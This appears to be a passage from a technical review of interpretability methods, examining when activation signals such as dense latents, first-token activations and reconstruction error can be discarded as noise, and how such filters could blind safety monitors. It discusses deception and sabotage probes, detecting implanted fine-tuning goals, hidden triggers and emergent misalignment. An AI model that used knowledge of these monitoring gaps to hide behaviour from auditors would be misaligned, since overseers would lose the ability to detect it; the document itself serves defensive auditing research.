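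The team interpreted δ_j in two ways. They inserted the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also used the vector to steer the fine-tuned model as it responded to ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens included "Culinary", and the steered model responded to a request for a joke with text about a cake-baking method.

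To measure how useful this was, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out what a model had been trained on. They tested the agent on 33 fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment and one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The agent identified at least the broad goal in 91% of cases after five exchanges with the models. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges.

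The main experiments used the first five token positions. The researchers ignored the first three tokens only when calculating the typical activation norm, which they needed to scale δ_j, because early tokens often have unusually large norms. The most informative position varied between models. When the agent received results from only one position, it did about equally well with any of the first few. Later positions, up to the 128th, generally carried less information but still revealed the training goal.

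Dropping only the first token would therefore not have hidden the traces, but a stricter filter could have. Engels and colleagues, for example, discarded the first 200 tokens of each text when they studied reconstruction error. That filter would remove every position that Minder and colleagues tested.

The first token played a part in the discovery. The team was looking for the directions in which the differences vary most on unrelated text, and one direction dominated. It came from the first token, whose difference was very large because the token acts as an attention sink. Researchers who had already discarded that token as an artifact would have had to notice the traces another way. But the first token can also be misleading. In Gemma 3 1B, reading its activation produced many programming-related words even before any fine-tuning. This inflated the scores for a model trained on a false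 fact about code, so the team left that case out of its summary of this test.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ_j with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, but on unrelated text they improved in two of three models. This makes sense if every training example shares a topic, because a model can then lower its loss by representing that topic all the time.

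Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the traces. In tests on implanted false facts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the broad goal when half the data was unrelated text. The researchers also found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training, which covers many topics. But models trained on harmful advice stayed misaligned when the team mixed in unrelated conversations, even though the traces became weaker, so a missing trace is poor evidence that a model is safe.

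For an audit of a narrowly fine-tuned model, the traces meet the standard if the auditor's filter removes early tokens, because the agent failed in most cases without the traces and including them would change the result. However, output scores also contain this information. *Diff Mining* compares the scores of the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text and finds tokens that reveal the training goal. The traces also affect what researchers can conclude when they test auditing methods on models with deliberately implanted behaviours, as many do. A method that succeeds on these models may rely on a trace that a more realistic model would lack.

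### Raw probes and useful exclusions

A probe on raw activations avoids most of the filters in earlier sections. It needs no dictionary, so it can use information that an SAE would put in a dead latent, a dense latent or the reconstruction error. Recent detectors take this approach. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes for sabotage and deception directly on the residual stream at six layers. For an activation h at layer ℓ, its linear probe computes

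s_ℓ = w_ℓ · h / κ_ℓ + b_ℓ

where κ_ℓ is the typical norm at that layer, measured on 512 training examples. This scaling leaves outlier dimensions in the vector.

Such a probe still reads only some of the model's signals. *Telling FIBS* uses layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth and only certain token positions. Whether to include formatting tokens is a particularly important choice. Smith and colleagues found that a probe on the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well as one that searched the whole prompt, perhaps because the model gathers information about harmful intent there. OpenAI's latent −1 was also most active on a formatting token. A rule that dropped all formatting tokens as meaningless would have removed the best position in both cases.

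SAEs can also help to reveal when a raw probe might learn an accidental difference between datasets. While inspecting the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless training data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by treating every instruction as harmful. The team made the formatting of the two datasets consistent before training the final probes. The raw probes would probably have done worse on new prompts without this change, so the comparison understates how useful the SAE was, although the team thought that simpler methods could have found the same problem.

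Researchers can also remove the misleading latents. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They reduced this reliance by identifying and removing the latents related to gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

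In these examples, leaving out a real signal improved the result. The latents for question marks and gender carried information that a model needs for other purposes, but the researchers knew what they were removing and why it was irrelevant to the task. By contrast, a default cut-off on firing frequency, rank or norm removes signals that nobody has examined.

### Exclusions without a safety test

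The evidence above covers only reconstruction error, low-ranked latents and early tokens. None of these studies checked whether a safety monitor loses accuracy when researchers suppress dense latents. Smith and colleagues trained both their frequency-penalised SAEs and their harmful-intent probes on layer 20 of the same model, so they could have tested this by training the same probe on reconstructions from SAEs with and without the penalty.

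Dead and rare latents have also not been tested directly, even though a hidden trigger might activate only a rare latent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a harmless reference model to match a suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. This can reveal a trigger that the auditor did not know about, but because the method doesn't use latents, it doesn't show whether the usual cut-offs on latents would have hidden the trigger.

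Researchers still need to test whether deleting outlier dimensions and retraining a deception probe lowers the probe's accuracy. A drop is plausible because Rudman and colleagues could read fine-tuned classifiers' answers from a single coordinate, but those classifiers' tasks had nothing to do with deception. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning already use attention sinks, but the possible role of later sinks in tagging text has no safety test. Neither do the nodes that researchers prune from attribution graphs, or the registers and high-norm patches in vision transformers. A monitor for harmful images that read only ordinary patches, for example, could miss information about the whole scene that the model had moved into its registers.

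## Tests for deciding that a signal is noise

Two tests of the same signal can disagree because they measure different things. For example, setting the massive activations in Llama 2 to zero ruined the model, but replacing them with their average did not. "Noise" can mean that a signal has no effect on behaviour, that it disappears when researchers retrain their tool, that it also appears in a network that has learned nothing, or that it has no pattern. Researchers also often take low variance as a sign that a signal doesn't matter. Each of these criteria suggests a test, and the tests can fail in different ways.

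### Removing the signal

The most direct test replaces the signal with something else and measures how much worse the model gets:

effect = loss with the signal replaced − normal loss

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a precise version of "no effect". Write ψ for everything the network computes after a certain layer, and X for a set of activations at that layer. A change v is in the behavioural null-space if

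ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every h in X

A signal in this space is noise in the causal sense for the inputs X, because changing it does not alter the output on them. The same change may alter the output on other inputs.

Average loss can hide a signal's effect on rare tokens. If removing a signal raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 100,000 and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.00005 nats, which most studies would round to zero. Removing a latent that responds to a hidden trigger could produce this pattern, so researchers should report the most affected tokens as well as the average.

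The result also depends on the replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several options, including these four:

| Method | Replacement | What a rise in loss can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The model needs the signal's usual size, its content, or both |
| Mean ablation | Average over many texts | The model uses the way the signal varies |
| Resample ablation | The value from another text | The model uses the variation, or the wrong value misled it |
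| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | No constant can fully replace the signal |

A component that always outputs 10 carries no information about the text. But if a later unit computes ReLU(x − 9) from that output, zero ablation changes the unit's output from 1 to 0, while mean ablation leaves it at 1. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method for a similar reason: zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range. In its experiments, researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

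Mean ablation replaces a coordinate with its average, which can be an unnatural value. If a coordinate is 50 on half of the inputs and 150 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 100, a value it never normally takes. Resampling avoids this for a single coordinate by using its value from another text, but it may insert information about that text.

The test itself may exclude some signals. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* leaves each component's output at the first position unchanged, even in zero ablation, because that output does not depend on the text. This is sensible, since zeroing a massive activation can disrupt the model, but the measured effect of removing a component therefore omits what the component does at the first token.

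### When something else takes over

If an ablation has no effect, another part of the model may have compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate some attention heads in a language model, other heads become more important.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair after removing individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens. If a head directly adds 2 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 1.5. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, though it was incomplete. For each head, the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect, to make sure they were measuring the repair of its actual role.

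Duplication can also make useful signals look like noise. If two signals both carry the answer and the model needs only one, removing either one alone has no effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will discard both. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 signals have more than a million combinations. But a filter drops all the signals it marks as noise at once, so the most relevant test is to remove them all together.

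That test can still miss duplication between the dropped signals and the ones the researcher kept. To find it, a researcher can remove the kept signals instead and check how much the model can still do with the dropped ones.

### When an intervention creates the effect

An intervention can also make an unused signal look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network of three hidden units. The network turns its input x into h = (x, 0, x) and then computes

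output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input but replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. If x is 1 in the current run and 5 in the other, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ instead changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

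The second patch works just as well, even though it uses two units that do nothing in normal operation. The disconnected unit h₁ supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit h₂.

The team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John gives something to the other person, so the answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer. Patching along the direction trained on one MLP block's activations reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation increased the preference by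 8%, so patching one direction appeared to have a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, enough that the model favoured the wrong name on average. With its disconnected part removed, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that a correct explanation can fail the check. In the toy network, they took the direction of h₃ and removed the part that does not affect the output, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the way to 5.

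However, this calculation keeps the remainder at its reduced length. When rescaled to length one, the remainder moves the output all the way to 5. The remainder of the "illusory" diagonal does the same, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1). The check therefore cannot distinguish the two cases in a network this small.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result, in which patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues think this patching failed to find any relevant structure, since they had reached about 85% on another task. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components share the signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. That argument is reasonable for a shared signal, but it doesn't show that this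 MLP block contributes to the signal in normal operation.

After a successful patch, the researcher still needs to show that the discarded signal varies on ordinary inputs and that later weights read it. In the toy network, h₁ meets only the first of these two requirements, h₂ only the second, and h₃ both.

### How often interventions mislead

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods (patching with average differences, inserting SAE reconstructions, and DAS) all push activations outside their natural distribution. This is easy to do by accident. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway the model does not normally use.

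Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested whether researchers can detect the misleading cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. Liu and Chen could tell which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on the pathways by switching the pathways off and repeating the intervention.

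An activation's distance from the nearest natural activations was a misleading warning sign on a task about choosing "he" or "she". It was worse than chance at identifying successes that had used a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21–0.46), because those successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

Liu and Chen used a better check. They limited each neuron later in the network to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in only some of these cases.

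In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when DAS had to avoid the directions the model most likely uses. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring about simple patches, although the check can miss pathways whose neurons stay in range. Directions found by optimising for an effect need more scrutiny.

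### Training the tool again

If a signal is an accident of SAE training, it should disappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the overall similarity of their directions. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, and two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

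Latents that did not recur were harder to interpret on average, but many had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Discarding every latent that does not recur would therefore remove some interpretable ones.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates how often each latent recurs. Its main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2:

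reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a matching latent / 95

About 52% of latents had a rate of at least 95%, and 10% had a rate of at most 5%. The researchers then removed latents from the reconstruction, taking out four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable ones fire less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable with 10 billion tokens.

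Latents that don't recur across SAEs could still describe something real. In one experiment, researchers built artificial activations with 32 coordinates from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 features appeared in nearly every SAE, while those in the plane appeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was present throughout, but an SAE can describe it with many different sets of directions. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports the same for dense latents in language models.

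A better test therefore compares subspaces, but large subspaces overlap by chance. On average, a random subspace that covers a fraction r of all dimensions contains a fraction r of any vector's squared length. The unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 60%. In Gemma 2 2B, a dense subspace with 100 of the 2,304 dimensions would overlap with a random vector by only about 4%, so recurrence is much more informative. For GPT-2, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction in one SAE worked almost as well on another. This is stronger evidence than overlap, and it suggests that these latents occupy a shared region.

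The outcome also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but those SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. The SAEs being compared must also be trained with different seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in the original Gemma Scope, so agreement between two of those SAEs is weak evidence of reproducibility.

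Recurrence in every training run of the tool rules out chance in the training as the cause of a signal. The signal can still be an artifact, because a flaw in the method can produce it every time. For example, early SAE latents that almost never fired had similar encoder vectors in every run.

### Comparing with a random network

A null model is a version of the experiment that lacks whatever the researcher hopes to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the latents got automatic interpretability scores close to those from trained models. As a control, the team replaced a trained model's word embeddings with random vectors, using a new vector each time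 a word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The two kinds of latents did differ in complexity. In a random network, latents at every depth tended to fire on only one or a few tokens each. In a trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. The team measured this variety with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. A latent that fires only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

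Other measures distinguish trained from untrained networks better. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs on a trained and an untrained Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs did better on most measures, especially when only a few latents served as a probe. But the untrained model's SAEs scored higher on a measure of how selectively latents affect a probe, perhaps because probes on that model are less accurate to begin with. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the share of stable latents drops sharply in a random GPT-2, though many of its latents still get plausible explanations. Checking whether latents recur can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show up in interpretability scores.

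In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the SAE random. One version froze the decoder directions at random values, and another used a random encoder. A third let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
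|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because the gaps are small, good scores don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. However, the third version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. Training can then move 36% of the direction's squared length into any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

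If a pattern is just as common in the null model, it is not evidence of learned computation, but it isn't necessarily noise in the trained model. Heap and colleagues note that a random network may preserve structure that was already in the text, in which case the SAE describes something real but simple. A trained network could also have started with an accidental pattern and learned to use it.

The null model also matters. Whether SAE errors in GPT-2 looked unusually harmful depended largely on which random perturbation they were compared with. A useful null model keeps the properties the researcher considers irrelevant and removes only the one being tested.

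### Looking for a shorter description

Under another definition, from information theory, data are noise if no description of them is shorter than a complete list. Suppose a latent fires on half of the 1,000 tokens in a text. Listing whether it fired on each token takes 1,000 bits, one per token. A pattern in the firing can shorten this list, as the table shows.

| When the latent fires | Description | Length |
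|---|---|---|
| At random | A list of all 1,000 outcomes | 1,000 bits |
| On nouns and verbs, with 10% exceptions | The rule and a list of exceptions | About 470 bits plus the rule |
| Throughout the first half, then never | The position where it stops | About 10 bits |

The 470 bits come from the entropy formula, where p is the share of exceptions:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this is 0.47 bits per token. The rule also takes some bits, but the researcher counts them only once, however long the text is. The last row resembles a position latent, which seems random to someone who looks only at the words on which it fires.

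Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to whole SAEs. To describe one activation, one must name the active latents and give their values. With D latents in the dictionary, L0 of them active and B bits per value, this takes at most about

L0 · (B + log₂ D) bits

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value, the result is 1,405 bits per token. Listing the 768 coordinates directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. The other extreme, giving every possible 128-token text its own latent, takes about 2,006 bits, which is also more than the SAE's 1,405. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this case because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them, as in the formula.

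The comparison leaves out the 7% of the variance that the SAE's reconstruction doesn't explain, which favours the SAE. The error's typical size is √0.07, or 26%, of the original, so each coordinate needs about 1.9 fewer bits for the same precision. Listing the error would therefore take roughly 768 × 5.1 = 3,900 bits. Adding the latents brings the total to about 5,300 bits, hardly less than listing the activation itself. The SAE saves a lot of space only if the error doesn't matter or has a pattern that allows a shorter description.

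Description length can also help decide whether to split a frequent latent into rarer ones. Suppose two independent features each occur on 10% of tokens. Recording when two latents fire, one for each feature, takes 0.94 bits per token. Using three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", takes 0.95 bits. If the features instead occur together on 9% of tokens and alone on 1% each, two latents still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.60, so the split is worthwhile. Measures of sparsity always favour the three latents, because fewer are active on average. A penalty on frequent latents cannot distinguish the two cases either, because it does not depend on how features occur together.

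Finding a short description of a signal proves that it has a pattern, but failing to find one proves little, because no general method can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Irregular data can also be useful. A model that has memorised a thousand random phone numbers cannot store them in less space than the list requires, but it needs every digit to recall them correctly. The massive activations at the first token are almost constant, so they take very few bits to describe, but the model also fails when they are set to zero.

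### Allowing for the worst case

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation should make proving how well the model performs take less work than testing it on every input. The proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would lower the model's performance most.

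Researchers trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so testing a model on all of them is slow but feasible. Their explanation of how the models work is that a single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

| Proof | Computing steps | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
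| Test every input | About 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three pathways separately | About 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to allow for more unexplained parts. Some of these parts look like noise in an ordinary ablation. For example, the effect of a number's position on attention was so small that setting it to zero left accuracy at 99.9%.

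Small unexplained parts can add up in the worst case. Suppose 100 parts can each move a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically move it by about 1 in total, but if they all point the same way, they move it by 10. A correct answer that leads by 3 will usually stay ahead, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs cannot guarantee it. Gross and colleagues consider the build-up of such errors a key obstacle.

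A successful proof gives the strongest reason to ignore a signal, because it limits the damage that ignoring it can do across the whole set of inputs, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the signal matters. The method has worked here on a one-layer model with a simple task, so it is far from usable on the models in an actual safety audit.

### Why low variance is not enough

Many filters keep the parts of an activation that vary most, but a feature's variance is an unreliable measure of how much the network relies on it. A network can rely equally on two features while representing one much more strongly, an imbalance known as representation bias.

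Suppose an activation has two coordinates, 10a and b, where a and b are each +1 or −1 at random. The next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 1, so it receives a and b at equal strength. The first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. A reconstruction that keeps only the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance but loses b.

The three-unit network shows the opposite problem. Its disconnected unit h₁ supplies half of the variance but has no effect on the output. For a layer that adds up its inputs, a fairer measure multiplies each coordinate's variance by the square of the weight with which the layer reads it. In the example with a and b, this gives 100 × 0.1² = 1 and 1 × 1² = 1. In a deep network, the right weights depend on the input, so researchers still need to intervene.

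Explained variance also gives more weight to features that occur often. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Some features were active on about 6% of samples and others on a few in a million, and the most frequent 7% of features accounted for about half of all activity. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

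The failure had causes besides unequal frequency. When all features were equally common, the same three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK closely matched three of the 3,200 features, while the ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. An SAE can therefore have high explained variance and still miss almost all the features, so the variance in its error is a poor measure of how many are missing.

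### The seven exclusions compared

The table brings together the main tests from earlier sections. "Training" means retraining either the tool or the model.

| What researchers drop | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dense latents | Training, new seeds, ablation | Removing their subspace prevents new ones, and the subspace recurs. One pair affects the model's confidence. More than half remain unexplained. |
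| Dead and rare latents | Training with a better starting bias | Most dead latents in some models come from the tool. Some silent latents may only be rare. |
| Outlier dimensions | Ablation, training | Removing them does great damage in some models and little in others. New models can do without them. |
| First token | Ablation with zeros and averages, training | Llama 2 needs massive activations but not their variation. Later sinks may carry information. |
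| High-norm image patches | Ablation, moving the signal, training | Deleting the activity hurts, but a constant can replace it for classification. The patches' information moves to registers. |
| Reconstruction error | Adding parts back, matched random changes, probes | It affects predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Part of it may come from the SAE. |
| Error nodes and pruned nodes | Ablation in the original model | Graphs predict many effects of ablation, but what the error nodes contain is mostly unknown. |

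Only dead latents come close to being noise in general, and the evidence covers latents that were dead from the start of training, not every latent that stays silent in a sample. For the first token and the high-norm patches, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that a constant can serve the same function on the tasks researchers tested. The evidence on dense latents and reconstruction error counts against discarding either category as a whole. However, it does not support keeping every dense latent as a meaningful unit, because Sun and colleagues could not distinguish noisy mixtures from real dense features.

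The tests in the table are mostly ablations and changes to training. Tests on random networks would also be useful for dense latents and outlier dimensions. If an SAE on an untrained model had as many dense latents, their number would be weak evidence of learned computation, although the evidence that one pair controls confidence would still be valid.

### What a study should report

A study usually can't run every test on everything it leaves out. It can still give readers enough information to judge the exclusion by reporting four things:

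1. The exact filter, the reason for it, and how much data or how many units it removes.
2. The dropped part's share of the activations' squared norm.
3. Its share of the causal effect.
4. The main result with the dropped part included.

For the second item, write x_t for the activation at token t and d_t for the part that the filter removes. If the filter drops the whole token, d_t equals x_t. The share is

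norm share = Σ_t ‖d_t‖² / Σ_t ‖x_t‖²

Researchers should calculate a coordinate's share of the squared norm both before and after subtracting each coordinate's average. For example, a coordinate that is always 100, next to 767 coordinates of +1 or −1, has 93% of the squared norm before the subtraction and none after it. The 93% share means that the coordinate can distort similarity scores, and the zero share shows that it doesn't vary.

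For the third item, the study replaces the dropped part with its average and compares the damage with that from replacing the entire activation in the same way:

effect share = (loss without the dropped part − normal loss) / (loss without the activation − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2.0, replacing the suspected noise raises it to 2.1, and replacing everything raises it to 7.0, then the share is 0.1 / 5.0 = 2%. This looks small partly because replacing everything raises the loss so much, so the study should also report the increase of 0.1 and the most affected tokens. When a filter drops whole tokens, the study should compute the loss on the tokens that remain.

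Engels and colleagues provide a good example of the first item because they state why they dropped the first 200 tokens of each text and how many activations remained (about 247,000). A complete report would also include the norm and effect shares of those early tokens and the main measurements repeated on them.

The fourth item matters most, because a signal with a small share can still change a conclusion. If researchers cannot switch off the filter, for example because very long vectors would spoil the SAE's training, they can train a linear probe on the full activations or a separate SAE on the dropped part. They can then check whether either changes the answer to the study's question.
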